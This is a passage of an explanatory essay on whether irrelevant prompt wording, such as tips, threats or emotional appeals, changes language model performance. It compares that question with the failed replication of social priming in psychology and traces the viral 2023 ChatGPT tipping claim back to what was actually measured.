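# Testing whether irrelevant prompt features change language model performance

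## Language models, prompts and what counts as an irrelevant feature

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who use them trade advice about adding wording that has no bearing on the question. Some say that offering the model a tip improves its answer, that threatening it eliminates mistakes, or that telling it the month is December makes its answer shorter. Some of this advice may be right, but it is hard to check, partly because a model can give different answers to exactly the same words, and partly because people can mean different things when they say a trick "works".

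### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. For Claude, Anthropic's language model, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*.

Language models generate text by repeating two steps, according to course material from Bryn Mawr College (2025). The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text generated so far. The software then picks one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the text. Each pick affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so two answers that first differ by one word can end up quite different.

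Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 20 percent comes up about one time in five. A University of Washington course illustrates the difference with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France". Unrestricted sampling can give "accordion Tuesday gravel", because a vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens and sampling occasionally picks one. Most systems use a method between these two.

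Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token w a raw score s(w), and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidate tokens v. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first has a probability of 73 percent. At 0.5 it rises to 88 percent, and at 2 it falls to 62 percent. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

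A seed is the number that starts the random draws. The same seed and settings should produce the same draws, but OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at this, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Some newer models do not let the user set the temperature at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires programs to leave temperature out of requests to either model. Testers therefore often have to measure the randomness because they cannot switch it off.

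### Prompts, system prompts and benchmarks

A prompt is the text that goes into the model. In a chat application, it includes the user's message and, before that, a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the application. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a full example several thousand words long. Most of it concerns tone, formatting and refusals, but near the end there is a placeholder for the current date and time, so a user's prompt may contain today's date even if the user didn't type it. Programs use the model through an API (application programming interface), and Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to the published system prompts do not apply there. Someone who tests a model through the API may therefore be testing it without the system prompt that ordinary users have.

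A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually with known answers, for comparing models. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get 65 percent right, and skilled non-experts with full web access get 34 percent. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) used GPQA Diamond to test tips and threats on five models. Each version of the prompt was one condition, and each answer from a model was one run. Each model answered every question 25 times per condition, for a total of 4,950 runs.

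### Irrelevant features, instructions and hints

An irrelevant feature is text in a prompt that does not change the correct answer. Meincke and colleagues used several, including the tip "I'll tip you a $1000 dollars if you answer this question correctly," threats such as "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career!" A date can also be irrelevant, such as the line "Today is December 12" above an algebra problem.

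Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the question as well as on the text. A line giving today's date as December 12 is irrelevant to many questions but essential if the question is how many days remain until New Year. An emotional sentence can also add a fact or make a problem harder to read. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, had a model write their emotional sentences and explicitly prohibited it from changing the question's numbers, entities, scope, difficulty or facts. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which one self-contained sentence, such as a desperate plea, is added before or after an otherwise unchanged question.

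Other additions do change the task. An instruction to answer in one sentence, or in a particular data format, changes what counts as a good response. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) found that just asking for a specified output format changed at least 10 percent of a model's answers on text-classification tasks. A hint also changes the task, because it gives the model good or bad evidence about the answer.

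A user's mistaken belief about the answer can lower a model's accuracy much more than the user's mood. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports results for Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, which scored 78.25 percent on unmodified questions and 77.70 percent when an angry context was added. None of the eight contexts tested, which covered the user's mood, the user's relationship to the model and the stakes, changed accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points. When the prompt also contained the user's mistaken belief, accuracy dropped by between 4 and 11 points, depending on the context. If a test mixed the two kinds of text, researchers could easily attribute the effect of the mistaken belief to the mood.

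Real prompts often mix irrelevant features with relevant ones. One prompt tested by Meincke and colleagues told the model that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. This prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash by close to 10 points on a set of engineering questions, but it also told the model that it was an expert and asked it to accomplish the task fully, and those are instructions. Another prompt was written as an email from one colleague to another that threatened to shut the model down. Accuracy fell sharply for two Gemini models because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The email did not change the correct answer, but it made the task unclear.

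### Why an effect is possible at all

The probability of each next token depends on every token before it, including those in irrelevant text about tips or puppies. No step in the generation process filters that text out. Whether irrelevant text makes a difference depends on what the model learned in training, mostly from text written by people.

For example, the year in a prompt can change which words a model is likely to produce next. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and measured next-token probabilities. The models favored "was" and "were" for past years, and "is", "are" and "will" for later ones. The researchers found much the same pattern when they counted how often years and verb tenses occur together in the training text.

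The popular claims could be true for the same reason. People may write more carefully when someone is paying, or more curtly when they are angry, and perhaps they do less in December. If so, a model could have learned these associations from its training text. Salinas made a similar guess to Cohen in *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question*, suggesting that because greetings are common on some question-and-answer sites, a greeting might make a model answer more like those sites do.

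This argument shows that an effect could exist, but not whether it would improve or worsen performance, since threats in human writing also appear in quarrels, where the answers may be poor. It also doesn't guarantee that a cue will affect the behavior being tested. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different current year in the prompt, the models reported that year 94.6 percent of the time, but their choice of verb tense followed it only 1.7 percent of the time. Sensitivity to small changes in the prompt also varies between models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 50 open models and found that it was lower in larger models and in models with further supervised training on examples. According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), it is still poorly understood why prompts with the same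 meaning produce different outputs.

### Three claims that people run together

"Tipping changes what the model does" can mean that the output changes, that average performance changes, or that the change is large and reliable enough to be useful. Each claim needs different evidence.

The weakest claim about an irrelevant feature is that it changes the output, and this is almost always true. Salinas and Morstatter added a single space to the end of their prompts, and more than 500 of 11,000 answers from the ChatGPT model of the time changed. Accuracy fell from 78.6 to 78.4 percent, a net loss of roughly 20 correct answers, because nearly all the changes either canceled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Some of the 500 might have changed without the space, since they ran the model at temperature 0 and even that setting does not guarantee identical output.

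A change in average performance is a stronger claim, and the size of the change varies greatly with the kind of edit. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects earlier results on prompts that have the same meaning but different wording or layout, including a gap of 76 accuracy points between two formats. Such figures compare the best and worst of many prompts, so they are much larger than the expected gap between two prompts chosen in advance. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of adding a single emotional sentence to the prompt and found that most changes in accuracy were close to zero across six benchmarks and three models.

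Even a real change in average performance may not be useful, because it may not carry over to other models. In the tests by Salinas and Morstatter, the offer of a $10 tip raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2 model from 41.8 to 52.6 percent. The same offer lowered the accuracy of the largest Llama 2 model from 65.0 to 61.0 percent, and ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed. These models are from 2023 and the results are a poor guide to current ones, but applying a result from one model to another is still a problem.

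Meincke and colleagues found that prompt variations made little difference on average but changed scores on individual questions by up to 36 points, with no reliable way to predict which questions would gain. Chance accounts for some of these swings. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 runs with the identical prompt will differ by 36 points or more about once in 65 comparisons, and a study with 198 questions and eight prompt variations makes many comparisons. Chance would not explain predictable differences, even if they averaged out to zero. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotional sentence for each question, and report more reliable gains than from any fixed sentence.

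### Four statistical terms

Suppose a tester asks a model the same question 100 times without offering a tip and 100 times with the offer. It answers correctly 60 times without the offer and 66 times with it. Is that difference enough to conclude that the offer helped?

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tip had no effect. Here it is about 0.38, so two identical prompts would produce a gap of six or more in nearly four out of ten such tests. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the tip is useless.

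A confidence interval is a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If a tester repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true difference. In this example, the interval runs from roughly 7 points worse with the tip to 19 points better. This is more informative than the p-value alone because it shows how little the test has ruled out.

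The effect size is the size of the difference, here 6 percentage points. For a measurement such as answer length, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the individual measurements. If answers average 300 words in one condition and 320 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100 words, d is 0.2. With enough runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. On GPQA Diamond, with 4,950 runs per prompt, Meincke and colleagues found a 4-point difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash between the plain prompt and the one about the user's career, with a p-value of 0.002 and an interval from 1.4 to 6.5 points. They judged this difference small.

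Statistical power is the probability that a test will produce a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If the tip raised the success rate from 60 to 66 percent, a test with 100 runs per prompt would detect the effect only about 14 percent of the time. Reaching the usual 80 percent power would take about 1,000 runs per prompt. A nonsignificant result from 100 runs per prompt is therefore little evidence against a 6-point effect, because that result is likely whether or not the tip works.

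## How social priming failed to replicate

Social psychologists have studied a similar question in people. From the 1990s onward, they reported that small cues irrelevant to a task, such as a few words about old age, changed how people behaved. The early studies were small and found large effects. When other teams repeated them with more people, the effects mostly disappeared, and psychologists still disagree about why.

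### Semantic priming and social priming

Priming happens when exposure to one thing changes how a person responds to something later. One form, semantic priming, is well established. People recognize the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse". *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) traces this finding to a 1971 experiment. The usual explanation is that memory links related words, so activating one partly activates the others. The effect is large by the standards of psychology. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, with an average effect of d = 0.80.

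Semantic priming is also narrow. According to Shanks, Newell and colleagues (2013), in *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, priming from reading a word often disappears if the word reappears in a different typeface or if people hear it instead of seeing it. Unconscious influences, where researchers can show them at all, tend to last less than a second.

Social priming is the much bolder claim that a subtle cue can change what people do minutes later, in an unrelated task, without their noticing the influence. For example, reading words about old age is supposed to bring the idea of old age to mind and so make people walk more slowly. Shanks and colleagues found this surprising because the effect of reading "old" does not always carry over even to the same word in another typeface.

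### The hallway experiments

John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published the best-known evidence for social priming in 1996. They asked students to unscramble sets of words into sentences. For half of the students, the sets contained words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". As each student left, an assistant in the hallway secretly timed the student's walk with a stopwatch. The students who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment.

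Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a 2026 analysis by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, gives the effects as d = 1.04 in the first study and 0.79 in the second, with 30 people in each. A d of 1.04 means that the average student in the old-age group walked more slowly than about 85 percent of the other group, which is a very large effect for a handful of words. Other researchers later reported that thinking about politicians made people long-winded and that thinking about professors made them better at trivia.

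In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues in Brussels reported an attempt to repeat the hallway experiment. They worried that the original method's hand-operated stopwatch was imprecise and easy to bias. The person with the stopwatch did not know which words a student had seen, but the team worried that the experimenter who gave out the word task might have known, since a glance at the sheet was enough to tell.

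Their first experiment used 120 students, twice as many as the two original studies combined. Two hidden infrared sensors, 9.75 meters apart as in the original, timed their walk. The researchers surveyed 80 people to find words that French-speaking Belgians associate with old age, and they put the task sheets in envelopes so that the experimenters could not see which version a student had. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the distance, and the others took 6.39 seconds. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the original finding.

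The second experiment used 50 new participants and 10 experimenters, and varied what the experimenters believed. Half the experimenters were told that the old-age words would slow people down, and half that the words would speed people up. The briefing took an hour, and each experimenter's first "participant" was an actor who behaved as the briefing had predicted. The experimenters knew which participants had seen the old-age words, and they timed the walks with stopwatches while the hidden sensors also recorded the times.

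| What the experimenters expected | Timing method | Old-age words (seconds) | Neutral words (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

When experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors showed that students who had seen old-age words did walk more slowly, presumably because something in the experimenters' manner affected them. When experimenters expected faster walking, the sensors showed no real difference, but the experimenters' stopwatch timing made those students appear about 0.6 seconds faster.

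This second experiment was small too, with only five participants per experimenter, so its exact numbers are unreliable. Doyen and colleagues thought the words did have an effect, but only with support from the surroundings, such as an experimenter who expected it. Bargh replied that his own experimenter had not known the hypothesis or which words each student had seen. If so, the experimenter's expectations cannot explain his 1996 result. But his reply does not explain why the first Brussels experiment, which had a larger sample and better timing, produced no effect.

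### Kahneman's proposal and the multi-laboratory studies

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had featured priming prominently in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and the dispute worried him. In 2012 he wrote to Bargh and other leading priming researchers and proposed that they settle it by running rigorous replications themselves. The joint replication never happened, though Schimmack calculates that 400 people would have given it a 98 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.40. Bargh told a journalist that he would not ask graduate students to spend time on stigmatized research, and added, "I don't think anyone would believe me."

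Other psychologists organized large replications instead. One repeated a 1979 experiment in which Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences, many about hostile acts, and then rate an ambiguous character called Donald. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) reported 26 replications with 7,373 people. The difference in the main analysis was 0.08 points (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16), which was statistically significant and in the predicted direction but less than a thirtieth of the original effect. The researchers concluded that the method does not produce a practically detectable effect.

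O'Donnell and colleagues did the same for the 1998 professor study. In the original, people who had been thinking about intelligence scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia test than people who had been thinking about stupidity. To help prepare the replication, the original researchers reran their experiment twice and found a difference of only 2 or 3 points. The 23 laboratories that met the entry criteria then tested 4,493 students, who imagined themselves as either a professor or a soccer hooligan. A computer assigned the condition, so the experimenters did not know it. The professor group scored 0.14 points higher, with an interval from −0.71 to 1.00. Adding 17 laboratories that had missed the recruitment targets changed the difference to −0.02 points.

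A null result like this could mean that the test was too crude to detect an effect. Shanks and colleagues checked for that in an earlier series of nine experiments with 475 people. They found no effect of thinking about professors or hooligans, but paying people for correct answers raised scores from about 39 to 45 percent. The payment was a positive control, a manipulation that should work and so shows whether the test can detect a difference. This control was small, with 20 people in each group.

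Many psychology findings besides priming have failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published replications of 100 studies from psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did, and the average effect was about half its original size. About a quarter of the social psychology studies replicated, compared with about half of the cognitive psychology studies. Priming has done unusually badly compared with these rates.

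### An average of 0.37 and an average of zero

Two reviews of the priming literature appear to contradict each other. In one, Dai and colleagues pooled 351 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.37. The effect stayed positive after several statistical corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and not failures. They concluded that the effect is real and robust.

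Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked only at close replications, which follow the original materials and procedure as nearly as possible. They found 70 such replications, covering 49 different findings and about 30,000 people. The results depended most on who had done the replication.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d |
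|---|---|---|---|
| Included an author of the original study | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Bad luck is unlikely to explain why none of the 52 independent replications succeeded. The median replication had 126 people, which gives about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.37. If the true effect were that large in every case, about half of the replications should have succeeded. If there were no effect, each would still have a 2.5 percent chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, and there would be about a one in four chance that none of the 52 got one.

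Both averages can be correct because they describe different sets of studies. If a hundred teams test a cue that does nothing, two or three will get a significant result in the predicted direction by chance. If only those teams publish, the published studies will show a substantial average effect, and statistical corrections can only estimate the missing results. Close replications are less affected by this bias, particularly when the researchers have committed to publishing whatever they find.

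There is good evidence that this happened. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) reports a meta-analysis of 246 experiments on reminders of money, in which 62 percent of the ordinary studies had positive results, against 11 percent of the preregistered ones, whose authors had recorded their methods and analysis in advance. Replication Index's *Priming*, a critique of Dai and colleagues, reports that only three of the 224 reports in Dai and colleagues' analysis were preregistered and that the average effect in preregistered studies was about 0.02. Preregistered studies also succeeded less often among the close replications collected by Mac Giolla and colleagues, with 1 success in 27, compared with 11 in the other 43.

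Some of the average effect of 0.37 may still be real. Dai and colleagues averaged over very different cues and outcomes, and most of the cues were plainly visible. Nobody disputes that a visible cue can work in ordinary ways, for example by hinting at what the experimenter wants. The 52 independent replications are also not a random sample of priming studies. They tested 35 findings, and the teams may have picked ones they already doubted. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this and argue only that the burden of proof is back on those who believe in priming. That seems right, given that so many findings were tested and all of them failed to replicate.

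### How earlier failures went unnoticed

The hallway effect had failed to appear even before the Brussels study. Schimmack collected every test of old-age priming published by 2012, 15 tests from 8 articles. In 1998, two years after the original study, Dutch researchers ran the comparison twice and got d = 0.25 and 0.29. Neither result was significant, and both effects were about a quarter to a third the size of Bargh's. Another team found an effect only among people high in self-consciousness. A third got d = −0.05 overall but found a difference that depended on the instructions for a word puzzle.

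None of these articles was presented as a failed replication. Psychologists at the time focused more on whether an effect was significant, and in which direction, than on how large it was. If the main effect was weak but some additional condition seemed to change it, they could publish the condition as a discovery. The claim changed from "old-age words slow people down" to "old-age words slow some people down in some circumstances", and Bargh later cited several of these articles as support.

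Replication Index estimates an average effect of d = 0.42 across the 15 tests after correcting for publication bias, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.10 to 1.03. The evidence published by 2012 was compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one, so the null result from Brussels did not contradict it. The correction is shaky because it uses only 15 tests. Psychologists have also mentioned several unpublished failures, which would probably lower the average if included.

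If the true effect had been 0.42, a study of 30 people would have had about a 20 percent chance of reaching significance, and two such studies would have had about a 4 percent chance of both reaching it. Bargh and colleagues may have been lucky, or something particular to their setup may have inflated the effect. The same team ran both studies, and both were tiny, so the successful repeat was weaker confirmation than it appeared.

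Conceptual replication made the problem worse. In a conceptual replication, researchers deliberately change parts of the original study to see whether the idea still holds. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* warns that relying on these instead of close replications may add to publication bias. Researchers who find an effect can publish it as a new result, but if they find nothing, they can blame the changed procedure and try something else.

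### The case for hidden moderators

Defenders of priming have a serious argument. In the theory, a cue works through what it means to a person, and meanings vary. "Professor" and "hooligan" may not suggest the same things to a student in Colombia today as they did to a Dutch student in the 1990s, so copying the old materials word for word could produce a different cue. On this view, a failed replication is probably due to a hidden moderator, an unidentified condition that switches the effect on or off. The second Brussels experiment could be an example, since the old-age words seemed to work only with certain experimenters.

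The second part of the defense concerns the participants. *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* (Baumeister, Bushman and Tice, 2023) reviewed 36 multi-laboratory replications across the field, only four of which had succeeded. The laboratories often threw out 20 to 40 percent of their data because participants had not paid attention or had made too many errors. In many cases the manipulation had failed. For example, a study meant to make people sad does not test the effects of sadness if they end up no sadder than the control group. None of the complete failures included live interaction with another person, while most of the successes and partial successes did.

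They also argue that replicators have biases of their own. A researcher testing a new theory has every reason to make sure participants are interested and understand the task, while one who contributes a small part of a big project will get a publication whatever the result, and may just want to finish. Journals may even prefer failed replications because they are news, and a survey of economics editors found that the editors did prefer them.

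These points deserve some weight, especially the one about failed manipulations, but they are not enough to defend priming. Baumeister and colleagues themselves count one success in 17 multi-laboratory attempts, and they doubt that one. Researchers in that study referred to people as "consumers" instead of "individuals" and asked how much water they would conserve, and "consume" is close to the opposite of "conserve". The link with live interaction is based on a handful of successes, and the reviewers found it after the results were in. It also does not fit the first Brussels experiment, in which an experimenter stayed in the room throughout and the effect did not appear.

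A lack of skill among the replicators does not seem to explain the failures either. More than 160 researchers took part in the 52 independent replications. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* describes an analysis of a multi-laboratory study on priming people's commitment to their partners. Experienced researchers in that study got no larger effects than novices.

The deeper problem with hidden moderators is that there are infinitely many of them. Every replication differs from the original study in the weather, the building, the year and countless other ways, and if any difference can excuse a failure, no result could count against the theory. To use a moderator as evidence, researchers have to name it before the data come in and then test it. O'Donnell and colleagues did some of this. The professor effect had originally appeared only in men, so they recruited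 enough men and women to check, and found an effect of about 0.01 points for men and 0.02 for women. Country and testing in groups made no clear difference either.

The same study shows how researchers can find a moderator after the fact. About a third of the participants had not suspected any link between the two tasks, and among them the professor group scored 2.3 points higher, with an interval that excluded zero. This fits the theory that priming works only when people are unaware of it. But the researchers found this difference while exploring the data, and it shrank to 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero, when they added the other 17 laboratories. The idea that priming depends on unawareness would be a reasonable hypothesis for a new study.

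A second project on the hostility effect provided the best test of the defense. Critics had complained that the 2018 replication took place in crowded lecture halls with materials that might have been outdated. In 2021 McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues addressed these complaints in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. They moved the study into laboratories, where each of 29 teams ran both the original version and a version with materials pretested on local participants. They excluded people who failed attention checks or suspected the study's purpose, and they included positive controls, such as whether men reported being taller than women. The analysts worked on data in which the conditions were labeled only A and B.

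The positive controls worked, and men were about 8 centimeters taller than women. The priming effect was d = 0.09 with the original materials and about 0.05 with the local ones, and neither was significant. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.35 in advance, the smallest effect that a typical laboratory could routinely detect, and an equivalence test showed that both effects were smaller than that. They could not rule out an effect as small as 0.15 with the original materials. The study also excluded about a third of its participants, more of them from the hostile condition, so part of the complaint about engagement still applies. Even so, the moderators that the critics had named did not restore the effect.

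### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

The failure to replicate social priming does not show that tips and threats have no effect on language models. An irrelevant sentence almost always changes a model's output at least a little, whereas a person can read the word "bingo" and walk down a hallway exactly as before. It is uncertain whether the model's average performance also changes.

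The biggest practical difference between testing people and testing prompts is cost. Bargh and colleagues had 15 people in each group, and recruiting several thousand took dozens of laboratories. A tester can run a fixed version of a model thousands of times in an afternoon for little money, and Meincke and colleagues ran each prompt 4,950 times. The same model can also answer the same question with and without the tip, starting fresh each time, whereas a student who has read the old-age words can't be tested again as if they hadn't. An underpowered test of a prompt is therefore rarely excusable, and readers can judge one more strictly than a psychology study from the 1990s.

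Hidden moderators are also easier to track down. When two tests of a tip disagree, the cause may be the model version, the system prompt, the question set or the scoring method, and a tester can usually change these one at a time. Some moderators are real. Salinas and Morstatter found that the same tip helped one Llama 2 model and hurt another. But providers do withdraw old models, and then nobody can repeat the original test exactly.

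Thousands of runs of one model give a precise answer about that model on those questions, but they are closer to testing one person very thoroughly than to testing thousands of people. The 23 laboratories in the professor study sampled students from 13 countries, and the equivalent for language models is to use several models and several sets of questions. Because runs are cheap, one person can also do selective reporting on a scale that used to take a whole field. Someone who tries 50 phrasings that have no effect can expect two or three to have p-values below 0.05, and can post the best one without mentioning the other 49.

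### Standards for testing a prompt

The most important standard is independent replication. In priming research, a successful repeat by the original researchers turned out to be very little evidence that anyone else could get the effect. Language model tests carry a similar risk, because if the first test had a scoring bug, rerunning the same script will reproduce it, however many runs it uses. A useful replication tests the same tip on the same model, but is done by someone else who has written their own code and has no stake in the result.

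A replication also has to find an effect of similar size to the original. An effect of 0.08 points where the original found 3 does not support the original claim, even though it has the same direction and a significant p-value. Comparing an effect with that of a more direct method helps show whether its size is plausible. Shanks and Vadillo note that one meta-analysis of field studies estimated the effect of subtle goal cues, such as a photograph of a woman winning a race, at d = 0.68, while openly setting people a goal has an average effect of 0.34. A subtle cue is unlikely to work twice as well as an explicit goal, so the larger figure is probably an overestimate. A tester who finds that offering a model a tip makes its answers much longer could ask it directly for a longer answer and compare the two effects.

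Measurement should be blind, because experimenters using stopwatches in Brussels recorded a speed-up that never happened. Scoring answers automatically against a key avoids this bias, as the infrared sensors did. If people or another model judge the quality of answers, they should not know which prompt produced which answer. This takes some care, since an answer may reveal its prompt, for example by thanking the user for a tip.

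Anyone who believes that a prompt works only under certain conditions should name those conditions before running the test. "Offering the model a tip helps on hard questions" is a fair hypothesis if the tester has defined "hard" beforehand. If the idea came from looking at the results, it must be tested on new questions before it counts as a finding.

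## Tracing a claim back to what was measured

Prompting advice usually comes as a single line, such as "offer ChatGPT a tip and it gives better answers", without any details of the original test. Before repeating that test, a tester has to trace the advice back to the earliest reported result and record the model, the exact prompt, the task, the outcome, the number of runs and the comparison. The tester should also note any of these that are missing.

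### The tipping test of December 2023

The tipping claim is easy to trace because most people who repeated it named their source. *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier*, published by eDiscovery Today on December 11, 2023, suggested tipping to its readers, who work in legal technology. It credited Cecily Mauran's article on the news site Mashable, *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*. Mauran credited the programmer Theia Vogel, who posts on X as thebes (@voooooogel). The trace ends with Vogel, who had run the model.

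The test grew out of a joke Vogel posted on November 28 about ChatGPT asking for a tip after checking some code. Another user, Abram Jackson, wondered whether a tip would improve its performance. On December 1 Vogel reported having tried it and wrote "IT ACTUALLY WORKS". Windows Central reproduced the post in *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*.

| Item | Vogel's test |
|---|---|
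| Model | GPT-4 Turbo, which was new at the time |
| Prompt | The request alone, or followed by "I won't tip, by the way," or by an offer of $20 or $200 "for a perfect solution!" |
| Task | One request for the code of a simple convnet, a type of neural network |
| Outcome | Length of the answer |
| Runs | Five per condition |
| Comparison | The same request with nothing added |

The answers were 11 percent longer with the $200 offer, 6 percent longer with the $20 offer and 2 percent shorter when Vogel refused to tip.

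Even this short record needs checking, because the reports disagree. Mauran gives the percentages relative to the average answer, but Search Engine Journal, in *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses*, gives them relative to a baseline prompt. The baseline is more likely, because the three figures average 5 percent, and differences from their own average would average zero. Windows Central misreported the conditions, describing Vogel as refusing to tip if the answer was badly structured.

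Jackson had asked about performance and Vogel had measured length, so "it works" was already ambiguous in the original post. Vogel found that the extra text added detail and information and didn't mention the tip. This favors the longer answers, but nobody reported checking whether the code was better.

### From "longer" to "better"

Length is an easily measured proxy for what people care about. It was a reasonable one in late 2023, when many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and left out parts of the code they asked for. A longer answer would have sounded better to them. BGR reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and was looking for a fix.

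Mauran claimed only "longer" in her title, and she wrote that it was hard to prove that tipping ensured better service. But Mashable tested just two questions, comparing one answer with a tip to one without for each. The tipped answer was longer both times, which would happen one time in four if tips had no effect.

Other writers were less careful. Windows Central called the post a "study" and added the word "accurate", though Vogel had not measured accuracy. Superhuman AI, in *What happens when you give ChatGPT money*, put the news under a heading about improved performance, but correctly explained that Vogel had averaged the length of five answers. Search Engine Journal described the $20 result as a "6% improvement in output length". The newsletter AI Marketing School compared one answer with a $200 tip to one without, called this "our own research", and claimed in its title that the trick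 would triple the quality.

One test from this period did measure what the complaints were about. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a report from Aider, a tool for editing code with language models, describes 89 coding tasks that each required the model to move a piece of code without leaving any of it out. A program checked that the moved code was about as long as the original. Adding a prompt that said the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and had a trauma about truncated code made the scores worse. Changing the format the model used for its edits raised the score from 20 to 61 percent.

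The Aider prompt combined four appeals, so the test can't isolate the effect of the tip. Still, it found no benefit, and it used the same model family as Vogel's test, with many more tasks and a more relevant outcome.

### How the tip became a principle

Later in December, the tip appeared in a research paper, *Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023), which lists 26 principles for writing prompts. Most are ordinary advice, such as giving the model examples or breaking a task into steps. Principle 6 is to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" and principle 10 is to include "You will be penalized".

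For each principle, the researchers chose 20 questions and collected one answer with the principle and one without. Human raters then compared the two. The percentage increase in response quality, which the researchers called "boosting", averaged about 50 percent across models. Search Engine Journal reported an improvement of up to 45 percent from offering the model a tip.

The 45 percent figure looks like the share of questions on which raters preferred the new answer, and probably does not mean that answers became 45 percent better. Forty-five percent of 20 questions is 9 questions, and the 5 percent that Search Engine Journal gives for dropping polite phrases is 1 question. Bsharat and colleagues also say that principle 14 improved every question they tried it on.

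If the raters had to pick a winner every time, a useless sentence would win about 10 times out of 20, so 9 wins would be no evidence that the sentence helped. If they could call a tie, 9 wins might be a good result, depending on how many answers got worse, which the score doesn't include. The sample is also small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for 9 out of 20 runs from about 26 to 66 percent.

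Bsharat and colleagues do not report whether the raters knew which prompt had produced which answer. Knowing might have biased them, as it biased the experimenters with stopwatches in Brussels. The paper's opening example also combines the tip with a request to explain the subject simply, which is a relevant instruction. Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited selection of questions and that other raters might judge differently.

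These caveats were easy to lose because a list of principles is easier to copy than the evidence for it. Adventures in CRE's *Overview of 26 prompt principles* (2024), a handout from a training site for commercial real estate, lists the principles as short entries such as "Repeat specific words or phrases for emphasis", without any results. Readers of such a list can't tell that giving the model examples and offering it a tip are very different kinds of advice.

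### What Woolf measured

In February 2024, the blogger Max Woolf tried to settle whether tipping improves ChatGPT's answers by collecting more data, in *Does Offering ChatGPT a Tip Cause it to Generate Better Text?* He had used a tip in an earlier demonstration, and a commenter had objected that there was no way to quantify its effect. Woolf pointed out that the viral evidence measured length, and that a long answer may just be full of tangents, so he designed a task where longer was not better.

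He asked a version of GPT-3.5 to write stories of exactly 200 characters about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. He generated 100 stories with the plain prompt and 100 for each of 18 incentives. The incentives were nine rewards, from a $500 tip to guaranteed entry into Heaven, and nine penalties, from a $500 fine to death.

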